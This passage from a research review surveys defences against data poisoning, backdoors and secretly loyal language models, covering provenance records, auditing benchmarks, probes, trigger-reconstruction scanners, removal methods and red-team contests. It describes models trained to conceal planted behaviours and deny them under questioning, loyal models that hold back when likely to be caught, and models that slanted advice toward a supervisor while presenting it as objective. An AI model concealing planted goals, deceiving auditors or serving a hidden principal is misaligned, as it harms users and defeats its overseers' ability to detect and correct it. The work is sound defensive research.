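Checking provenance avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on recognising poison. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different code. If a developer records the hash when the data arrives and checks it again before training, they can detect any change made in between, however harmless the new version looks. Publishers of image datasets can also provide hashes so that users can check the images they download later. This blocks attacks in which someone buys an expired domain and serves different images from it.

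Hashes take up little space. A common type is 32 bytes long, so hashes for the roughly six billion documents in a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take about 190 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. However, somebody has to check them. Two datasets of face photographs came with hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them.

Strict checking also throws away good data. Of the 3.3 million images listed in the 2018 dataset Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million online had presumably just changed size or format. Looser hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker could make a poisoned image that passes as the original.

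Changing the timing of snapshots can protect sources that change constantly. If Wikipedia saved its articles in a random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer time an edit to land just before a snapshot, which would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day to give moderators time to undo malicious edits. They catch about half of such edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Both measures would help less on small language editions and neglected articles, where fewer people are watching. The rest of the web has no moderators who could vouch for a correct version, and pages often change for innocent reasons.

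A full provenance record would go further than hashes. It would show which site, account or contractor each document came from, when it arrived, how the developer's software changed it, and which models trained on it. An investigator who found one poisoned example from a contractor could use the record to find all the contractor's other examples, including those that look innocent to someone reading them, and to identify which models need retraining. The record could also make a filter's flags more useful. One suspicious page among 100,000 means little, but 40 from sites registered in the same week deserve a closer look.

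Keeping such a record is much harder than storing hashes. The record has to follow each piece of text through extraction, the removal of duplicates, any rewriting by a model, and mixing with other data. In reinforcement learning with web access, the developer would also have to save a copy of every page the agent reads, because pages can change. Davidson's plan for preventing data poisoning makes the demanding assumption that developers track all their data.

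Provenance fails when the recorded source is itself hostile. A perfect record of an article from the Pravda network would confirm where the article came from, which helps only if the developer already distrusts the site. A malicious comment on a respected newspaper's website is worse, because the record would list the newspaper as the source unless it tracks comments separately. A contractor working for a foreign intelligence service might have a clean history until someone discovers the connection. The hash wouldn't reveal the poison in any of these cases, because it only shows whether the data has changed since it was hashed.

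Developers could train only on sources they trust. This seems realistic for post-training, because the datasets are smaller and the developer usually knows who supplied them. For pretraining, it would mean discarding most of the web, whose authors are largely unknown, and would probably produce a worse model than competitors have.

### What developers say they record

Public information about this is thin. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a goal of keeping comprehensive, central records of all the company's critical AI development by 1 January 2027. Anthropic wants to use AI to search those records for security threats and for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models have manipulated training. This is still only a target, though an ambitious one, and the public description doesn't commit Anthropic to recording where each training document came from. The public roadmap also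 omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers.

Anthropic also planned to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the published principles that Claude is meant to follow, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The plan covered only conflicts that Claude itself could detect. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also flagged nothing.

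The review's empty results are mildly reassuring about openly bad examples in Anthropic's post-training data. They are weak evidence against a backdoor, since a sample would easily miss a few hundred poisoned examples and Claude might not recognise them anyway. Stopping the review may have been a sensible use of staff time, but a run of empty results is a poor reason to drop a defence against rare attacks, because such defences will nearly always look unproductive. The review also didn't cover pretraining data, where an anonymous outsider has the best chance of inserting poisoned examples.

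Anthropic has made more concrete progress on protecting finished models from tampering. It has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which could expose an intruder who swapped in a doctored model. The check would not help if the original weights were poisoned.

Outsiders can't verify most of this. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies describe their pretraining datasets before a major training run, including any steps they have taken against poisoning. Companies could share this with the public or only with trusted partners, such as their home government. The details of filters seem better shared only with trusted partners, because attackers could use a published description to learn what to avoid.

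Companies that download an open-weight model are the least able to catch poisoned data. *ToxScreen* notes that they usually have no access to the training data, and that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned part. Without the data, they have nothing to filter or trace and can only examine the model itself.

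## Can hidden influence be found and removed in a finished model?

Auditors who have a model's weights can find some planted behaviours, especially a fixed response to a fixed trigger. They do much worse when the behaviour depends on a situation they haven't thought of. Removing a behaviour is harder still, because developers who don't know its trigger have no dependable way to remove it or to check that it has gone. An audit of the finished model is still the main defence for anyone who can't inspect the training data.

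### An auditing game with four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and others tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers) and to conceal this. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

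Auditors could recover the objective using tools that read the model's internal activity, and they also traced it to the training data that had planted it. Access to that data clearly helped, but four teams are too few to separate its effect from those of other access, skill and luck.

Asking the model directly was much less useful. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the results of direct questioning as mixed but gives no figure. In another 2025 exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

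Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because auditors can't investigate the same model again once they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and others therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The field still had only a handful of models to practise on.

### Scores on a larger benchmark

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, making one model for each combination.

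The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
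| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| The model's own version of the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The start of an answer for the model to continue, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Ten guesses is a generous allowance for the agent. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the scores don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator might do better.

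The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

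This is mildly encouraging about outsiders, because someone who can only publish web pages is more likely to plant documents than to control post-training, and would struggle to train a model not to confess. Without that training, the benchmark's models often admitted their behaviour when asked. But an attacker may not always need it. The loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted stayed hidden from direct questions, even though their training data had no category of examples devoted to denying the loyalty.

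One behaviour in the benchmark resembles a narrow loyalty. The target model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely detected this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a helper model got the target to write the user's messages, the target wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared the feedback given to users from different AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training against confession.

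The agent didn't always reach the right conclusion, even when it had useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A white-box tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Petri's summaries sometimes made the agent perform worse, because it followed up on what Petri had flagged instead of exploring for itself.

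### Reading the model's internal activity

The simplest white-box tool is a *linear probe*. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe turns them into a single score:

*score = w · h + b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, and *b* is a constant. Researchers can choose *w* by subtracting the average activations on examples of good behaviour from the average on examples of bad behaviour. A higher score then means that the model's current activations look more like those from the bad examples.

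In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and others tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. The researchers could build a successful probe from generic pairs of contrasting examples, without using the trigger.

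However, the probe reacts only when the trigger is already in the prompt. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender usually won't have. This is a serious problem for an audit before release, but it matters less in deployment, where the attacker supplies the trigger and a probe could then flag the prompt.

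Later work has not settled how far the result extends. In January 2026, Davidson wrote in a note for Forethought that detecting a password-activated loyalty without the password was an open problem. In May, Lamerton and Roger wrote that it was still unclear whether probes would work on models trained adversarially to deceive. They didn't try probes on their own loyal models, but suggested that others should. Attackers can also tamper with the monitoring models, so developers need to protect those too.

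A *sparse autoencoder* gives a more detailed picture. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, or features, using only a few at a time:

*h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …*

Each *d* is one feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is active. For any given word, nearly every *a* is zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. If a feature for criticism of governments is active during an unrelated conversation, an auditor has reason to investigate.

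On one of the benchmark's models, which was sceptical of AI regulation, this tool raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But several other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with one of them, an *activation oracle*, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Across the whole benchmark, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit.

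A loyalty may be particularly hard to recognise this way. A model that knows a lot about a president will have features for that president whether or not it is loyal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests looking for signs that the model gives one person special weight in its decisions, but warns that this may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. Another approach, so far only a proposal, is to look for signs that a model considered helping its principal and decided against it (*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*). A broadly loyal model would have to weigh many such opportunities, so it might leave evidence even in conversations where it did nothing wrong.

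Auditors who have an earlier version of the model can also compare it with the finished one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Julian Minder and others, in which an AI agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method should help against a doctored copy of a well-known open model, since the original is public. It wouldn't help if the pretraining data was poisoned, because the original would be affected too.

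### Scanners that reconstruct the trigger

If auditors could work out the trigger from the weights, they could simply try it and see what the model does. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that attempts this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the outputs often contain pieces of them.
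2. It looks for strings of text that recur across the outputs.
3. It scores each candidate string by how much it affects the model in the way a trigger does.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

*L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence]*

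Here *x* is the candidate string, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each signal. *L_attention* is low if the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *L_entropy* is low if the string makes the output very predictable, and *L_divergence* is low if it makes the model's normal answer unlikely. A real trigger should therefore have a low total.

The scanner also doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

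One detection method identified 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed sentence in response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These are good results, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted sentence, so the results are better evidence that the scanner works across different models than across different backdoors. Zero false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, which would be far too high for someone scanning thousands of public models. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its final step used one measure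 for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A defender would therefore have to at least guess what kind of behaviour to measure.

They also planted all their backdoors through fine-tuning. A few hundred poisoned web pages among billions might not leave memories that the scanner can extract, especially since it prompts the model with the opening of a chat. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner may miss some types of backdoor, and it doesn't work on models available only through a company's service.

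Another method can find prompts related to a backdoor's trigger without setting off the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the top-ranked group of prompts for a Llama 2 sleeper agent resembled the trigger, although none of them produced the planted response. For another model, whose trigger was a passage in archaic English, the method pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. An auditor would still have to recognise these as clues, but they narrow the search a lot.

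An auditor may fear a specific harmful action without knowing what would trigger it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers, considering only those with a meaning, such as a particular year. They looked for changes to the model's activations that would produce the harmful action, then used a sparse autoencoder to interpret those changes. This method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

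The white-box methods differ in what the defender needs to have or know beforehand.

| Method | What the defender needs besides the weights | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Inputs that contain the trigger, though not to build the probe | Sleeper agents built for research |
| Sparse autoencoders, in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues | An autoencoder for that model, and prompts that activate relevant features | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters |
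| Trigger search by Qin and colleagues | The harmful action | Toy backdoors, then more realistic ones |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | In practice, the kind of harmful output to measure | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models; the backdoored ones had 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Someone to interpret the prompts it finds | Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen models and others |

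None of these tests involved a model that used its own judgement to serve a principal. Scanners are least useful against such a model because it has no fixed trigger to reconstruct.

### A short list of suspects

Auditors have one advantage when looking for a secret loyalty, because it has to benefit someone. Only a limited number of people, companies and states have both a reason to make a model loyal to them and the means to do it, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost any string and an accidental goal could be almost anything.

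*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, by Banerjee, estimates about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider at the leading companies brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors can work through a list of that size, but these are one person's rough figures, and an outsider might favour a company or a cause that isn't on the list.

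For each suspected beneficiary, auditors need to know what a normal answer looks like. A model may speak warmly of a politician because most of its training text does, and a weak model may go along with an extreme request no matter who benefits. To account for this, auditors can use matched controls, asking the model the same question about politician A and comparable politicians B, C, D and E. If the model is much more willing to help A, that difference needs an explanation.

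In Lamerton and Roger's comparison of this kind, the real principal came out well ahead of the four others. It also stood out on three of four measures in longer conversations run by Petri. But in both tests the auditors already knew which situation activated the loyalty. When Petri had only the politician's name, the comparison showed no meaningful difference.

Choosing the controls is also difficult. If B to E are much less famous than A, the model may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to loyalty. But the model may also be loyal to them if they are too similar to A. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without examples of when to hold back, and it wrongly acted for other politicians in up to 19% of conversations. Most of these politicians were politically similar to the intended one. Comparing A only with close allies could therefore hide a real loyalty.

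Because the auditor usually doesn't know the activating situation either, they have to vary both. Suppose they have 50 possible principals and 40 possible circumstances, and run each combination 20 times:

*50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 audits*

The controls add nothing to the total, since each principal can serve as a control for the others. The total would be 20,000 with Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals and 1.6 million with 2,000 principals.

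Twenty runs per combination may be too few to find the loyalty. Suppose it appears in 18% of runs for the correct combination, while 6% of runs for every other combination look loyal by chance. An auditor who flags every combination with at least four loyal-looking runs has about a 50% chance of catching the correct one, and will also flag about 58 wrong ones. Another 100 runs for each flagged combination would rule out most of the wrong ones and add only about 6,000 audits, but it wouldn't find the loyalty if the first round missed it.

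Lamerton and Roger say that this brute-force search is too expensive even for a moderately broad list. That seems too pessimistic for a large developer, given how many transcripts Anthropic's monitors already flag each week. The search would be much harder for a small outside auditor. The more serious problem is probably that the 40 circumstances may not include the one that activates the loyalty. If activating it requires a password, even a perfect list of principals won't reveal the loyalty.

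In a January 2026 note, Davidson wrote that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. This presumably meant loyalties that are active much of the time, because Davidson also wrote there that password-activated ones are very hard for audits to catch. Lamerton and Roger's later results on a narrow loyalty therefore don't refute Davidson's view.

The benchmark suggests that Davidson's view is somewhat optimistic, even for loyalties that are often active. Many of its planted behaviours appear in ordinary conversations or on broad subjects, yet the agent found only about a third of them through chat and 58% with the best tool. A real audit could, however, run much longer than one of the agent's investigations and start with the most likely principals. Davidson is probably right about clumsy loyalties that act often, but auditors currently need either luck or a good guess about the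 principal to find a narrow one.

Banerjee suggests that a developer could also plant loyalties in its own test models, study the effects, and look for the same signs in other models. Attackers presumably want to check that the loyalty they planted works, so it has to be detectable to somebody who knows what to look for. Banerjee presents this approach only as a possibility, and it depends on defenders guessing roughly how the attacker planted the loyalty.

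### Removing a behaviour nobody can trigger

Further safety training may not remove a backdoor that a developer suspects but can't find. The best-known early evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and others, who trained models to produce a hostile sentence or write insecure code when a trigger appeared. As Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise the results, the backdoors resisted fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

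Ordinary training might fail to remove a planted response because it changes a model's weights mainly when the model makes mistakes. If the trigger never appears during training, the model makes no relevant mistakes, so training does little to change whatever connects the trigger to the response. Adversarial training may fail because the prompts that developers find aren't the real trigger, and the model can learn to ignore those prompts while still responding to the real one.

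Later experiments show that planted behaviour does not always persist. Hu and colleagues' planted command survived clean post-training, but some of Souly and colleagues' backdoors faded with enough clean data. Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster, but this is difficult to do when the behaviour is unknown.

One approach is to disturb the model's internal activity directly, without looking for the right prompt. This is called latent adversarial training, and in simplified form it solves:

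*min over θ of [max over δ of loss(θ, h + δ)]*

The inner step finds a small change *δ* to the activations *h* that makes the model behave as badly as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights *θ* so that the model behaves well despite this change. If a trigger works by pushing the activations in some direction, the method may find and neutralise that direction without finding the trigger. In the targeted version, the developer chooses which bad behaviour to provoke.

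*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors with unknown triggers in the models tested. This qualifies the pessimistic reading of *Sleeper Agents*, but it doesn't show that backdoors can be removed completely. To use the targeted method, developers also need some idea of what the bad behaviour is. They can easily think of insecure code, but are less likely to think of a slight bias towards one company in procurement advice.

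*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to encourage a poisoned model to reason about its behaviour until it can state what triggers its misaligned outputs. The developer could then train against that trigger directly. This method seems best suited to backdoors with a definite trigger, because a broadly loyal model may have no single trigger to report.

Davidson proposes experiments that rely on the defender acting last. A developer could plant ten harmless passwords of its own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also learns to ignore the attacker's. Or it could train in a master password that overrides the others and include it in every conversation. Both ideas depend on the model treating the unknown password like the known ones, which might not happen if the attacker planted theirs at a different stage or in a different way. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*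 still lists removal without knowing the trigger as an open question.

Even a successful removal would be hard to confirm. In an experiment, the researchers know the trigger, so they can test whether it still works afterwards. A developer who never found the trigger can only observe that the model behaves normally, which it also did before the attempted removal.

If a developer finds a loyalty and traces it to an attacker, the safest remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch without the poisoned data. Banerjee argues that the developer could have much more confidence in the new model once the attacker no longer has access. But this requires another training run, and it works only if the developer knows which data to leave out. A company that downloaded the model can't retrain it from scratch, so its best option is probably to switch to another model.

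## What work remains, and who would have to do it?

The biggest remaining tasks are to test much larger models, study loyalties that require judgement, find ways to remove behaviours whose triggers nobody knows, and build defences that still work when the attacker has studied them. Small research groups can do much of this work on open models, but only developers can record all their training data or run the largest experiments. Governments will probably have to make developers share the results with outsiders.

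### Two research programmes

Kwon and colleagues start from what researchers don't yet know. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes five kinds of work:

- Build *model organisms* (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it) with loyalties of different breadths.
- Test existing defences on them, since researchers developed many of these defences for ordinary backdoors.
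- Find out which ways of planting a loyalty are feasible.
- Check whether attackers could also corrupt the models that developers use as safety monitors.
- Look for ways to detect and remove a loyalty after training.

Davidson's January 2026 note for Forethought starts with how secure the developer is. It describes three situations and suggests how to divide additional research effort between them.

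| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops anyone swapping in different weights or a different prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Share of additional research effort | about 40% | about 55% | about 5% |

Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI could speed up the engineering that Plan A requires. But research on Plan A would reduce less risk, because complete records already give defenders a strong advantage. He expects companies to be in Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years, before the records are ready, so research on Plan B is more urgent. He doubts that Plan B would be enough in the long run, so he wants much of this research to measure the danger rather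 than perfect the defences.

Plan C, in which an attacker swaps in a doctored model, is the most dangerous, but machine-learning research can't prevent it. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* also lists a route that needs no training, which is to add a loyalty clause to the system prompt. The remedy for both is ordinary security, and research can only show companies how much they need it.

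The 5% is therefore a share of research, not of a company's total effort. The most urgent job for a company still at Plan C is to protect its models from being swapped.

Kwon and colleagues' programme covers more ground, including corrupted monitors and advice to governments. Davidson's shows more clearly which security measures are worth paying for. The two aren't independent assessments of the threat, because Davidson co-wrote *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* with eleven others, including Lamerton, Roger, Draganov, Banerjee, Pistillo and Evans. Much of the evidence on secret loyalties comes from this small group, so it would be useful for researchers with no stake in the idea to try to replicate the main results.

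### A contest between attackers and defenders

In Davidson's proposed experiments, a red team plants a behaviour and a blue team tries to detect it. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in deployment.

The teams take turns so that the organisers can tell which change made the difference. The blue team starts with the best current defences and keeps them fixed while the red team improves its attack. If the red team still can't win, the organisers give it more access or more information until it does. They then keep the winning attack fixed while the blue team improves its defences. If better techniques aren't enough, the organisers give the blue team an extra security measure and see whether it then wins.

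This last step is what connects the research to a company's decisions. Suppose a contest produced the following winners (the results are invented):

| | Attacker doesn't know the defences | Attacker knows the defences |
|---|---|---|
| **No record of training data** | Attacker wins | Attacker wins |
| **Complete record of training data** | Defender wins | Attacker wins |

In this example, the company would need to both record its data and restrict who knows how it filters and audits. Either measure alone would achieve nothing. If the defender had won both contests in the bottom row, secrecy would be unnecessary.

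A blue team could win every round by calling every model compromised, so the contest also needs many clean models. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, the blue team would have to clear about 300 clean models in a row. The outcome also depends on the red team's skill, since an intelligence service might break a defence that a few researchers couldn't. Davidson's ideal result is a set of defences that also works against new attacks.

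### Tests on larger models

The main public experiments on poisoned pretraining data stop at models with 13 billion parameters. A developer could fill this gap by planting a harmless behaviour, such as an odd sign-off, in a series of increasingly large models that it never releases. It would put each model through its normal post-training and measure how many poisoned documents it takes for the behaviour to survive. I would count the work a success if results from the smaller models correctly predicted the number for the largest. A clear finding that normal post-training removes the behaviour would be just as valuable.

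Universities can't do this alone, because at 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times as large needs ten times as much text and about 100 times as much computation. Developers could reduce both by resuming training from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, but that would leave out the early part of training.

Hu and colleagues made a start in October 2026 with small coding agents, and their results show why one run per model isn't enough. On a separate set of prompts that placed a rare string at random positions, the finished 4-billion-parameter models ran the planted command in 12.5% of single attempts on average (range 1.9% to 22.4%).

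### Loyalties that need judgement

Researchers don't yet know whether current methods can produce a model that finds its own ways to serve a principal. To test this, they could train a model to favour an invented company, then give it long tasks that include opportunities to help the company unlike any in its training. The attempt would succeed if the model helped this company more than similar ones across unfamiliar situations, and held back more often when it was likely to be caught. It would be reassuring if several capable teams tried this and repeatedly failed.

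The experiment should also measure how much data it takes to instil such a loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that this will take considerably more data than a simple backdoor, which would give filters more chances to catch some of it. But training on filtered, ordinary-looking data has already given a model positive sentiment towards a country. The same post lists whether such data could also instil a goal that the model pursues strategically as one of the most important open questions.

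The post also suggests giving an artificially loyal model access to a simulated AI-development project and recording what it tries to change. A loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but it can pass its loyalty to a successor only by influencing a few parts of the project, such as the training data, the weights, the system prompt or design decisions. If loyal models consistently interfered with the same parts, developers would know where to focus their monitoring.

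These experiments are only as good as the model organisms they use. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys the open-weight organisms in recent research on lie detection and auditing. It concludes that none comes with strong enough evidence of what the model believes to test lie detectors the way its authors want. For their own organisms, they check the model's written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief.

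*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases concerning race, gender and age in models for clinical tasks, then had an AI agent look for them. Using black-box tools, the agent found a bias more often when the model mentioned it more often (a correlation of 0.79). An audit's score may therefore partly reflect how often the researchers' training happened to make the model mention its bias. Future benchmarks should include test models that different teams made in different ways.

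Researchers can also look for favouritism that nobody planted. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models gave investment advice to a fictional company. Telling a model that it reported to a particular supervisor shifted its advice towards that supervisor's personal interests, and the model often presented this as objective business advice. The trials show that outsiders can test commercial models for favouritism that involves some judgement, although this favouritism wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it and the supervisor appeared in the prompt.

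### Finding and removing a behaviour without its trigger

A method from November 2026 comes closer to finding hidden behaviours without their triggers. If a model already has a behaviour that it shows only in rare situations, a little training might make it show that behaviour everywhere, whereas another model would have to learn it from scratch. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this by training models on open examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of the trainable weights. They compared the result with training that updated all of them:

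*R = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training*

A value near 1 means limited training brought out almost as much of the behaviour as full training did. If other models score much lower, the behaviour was probably already present.

The researchers first built five models with 8 billion parameters that behaved badly only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. Ten existing ways of provoking a model couldn't distinguish these from five clean controls, but limited training with 5% of the weights distinguished every pair. The same method also distinguished the original Qwen model from seven models in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. In a larger Qwen model that sometimes falsely claims to have run code, *R* was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for both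 angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, and has to try updating several different shares of the weights because updating too few or too many hides the difference. Kane and colleagues chose the seven benchmark models partly for their relatively clear behaviours, none of which was loyalty to a principal. They haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

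A good next test would use Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, with training examples for the politician they are loyal to and for a dozen comparable politicians. The method would succeed if the correct politician stood out without the auditor knowing what situation activated the loyalty.

Backdoor removal is further behind. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets a useful standard, that the repaired model should answer a prompt containing the trigger as though the trigger weren't there. However, its weight-editing method assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* addresses this gap by recovering a short trigger phrase from the weights of a small model. If that worked on larger models and less obvious triggers, defenders could combine the two approaches.

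Two papers from June 2026 study ways to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown, much as Davidson suggested with his extra passwords. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it out, hoping that this also weakens the unknown one because both rely on the same internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests that assumption by planting eight backdoors in a model, removing one and measuring the effect on the others. The eight include switching languages, changing the sentiment of an answer and writing in capitals, all far simpler than serving a principal.

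To test removal properly, one team would plant several behaviours at different stages of training, and another would try to remove them without knowing the behaviours or their triggers. The first team would then test the model with the real triggers. Removal would have succeeded if the planted behaviours appeared no more often than in a clean model and ordinary performance hadn't suffered.

### Defences that the attacker knows about

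A defence can look strong only because nobody has tried to get around it. Researchers could test for this by running the same contest twice and letting the red team study the defences before the second round. A robust defence would detect almost as many attacks in the second round as in the first. If detection fell sharply, companies would have a good reason to keep the details secret, but they would then depend on nobody stealing or leaking them.

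Records of training data should hold up better than filters, because knowing that a record exists doesn't help an attacker change it unnoticed. Testing a model afterwards to find out what it trained on is much less reliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested methods for detecting whether a model had trained on particular test questions, and they were right in only 201 of 335 cases (60%). Finding poison would be harder, because the investigators in this study knew which text to look for. The paper concludes that open records of where data came from are still the most reliable evidence. This is a strong argument for Davidson's Plan A, although a record won't reveal that a source the developer trusts is hostile.

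### What developers and governments do now

In January 2026, Davidson suspected that leading companies were at Plan C. This was an informed guess, and it is hard to check because a company that says nothing about a safeguard may not have one, or may not want attackers to know about it.

| Safeguard | Public evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for loyalty to particular people, companies or states | Kwon and colleagues urged developers to add them in 2026 | Probably not standard practice then, but companies may run them privately |
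| Complete records of training data | Anthropic aims to have central records of its critical AI development by January 2027 | Planned in part, with no public commitment to trace every document |
| Routine review of post-training data | Anthropic reviewed samples, found nothing new and stopped | Done, then discontinued |
| Limits on executives' access to training | Senior people still approve major decisions | Unknown, since approving a release is different from being able to alter a model |

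According to Pistillo and colleagues, chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees are among those who make the most consequential decisions. Keeping people in charge helps less against an executive who wants a model loyal to them than against a misaligned AI system. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" controls on the training pipeline, under which nobody, including executives, gets access just because of their position.

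Pistillo and colleagues report that AI systems now also generate and filter pretraining data, so a corrupted model could weaken the filter meant to catch poisoned data. They quote a warning from Anthropic that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Checking whether the monitors and filters are trustworthy may therefore deserve more attention than its place as one of five research directions implies. A developer could give the same planted examples to its own filter and to one from another company. If only the outside filter caught them, the developer would know to investigate its own.

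Companies choose what to disclose about automated AI research and how to measure it. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require specific disclosures about this research, or examination inside the companies by government assessors or independent evaluators. They want CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to create a reporting standard quickly. Their proposed measures concern how much authority companies give to AI, such as which decisions people must still make. A company could meet all of them without recording its training data or testing its AI systems for loyalties.

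The standard could easily include both. Companies wouldn't have to publish the details, because an assessor with confidential access could confirm that a safeguard exists and works without telling attackers how to avoid it.

Governments also have to deal with attackers whom companies can't punish. Banerjee and Aarne list the likely consequences as criminal prosecution for an insider, and diplomatic costs and possible sanctions for a state. Governments are also large customers, and Kwon and colleagues advise them to buy AI from several companies and to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the company they are evaluating.

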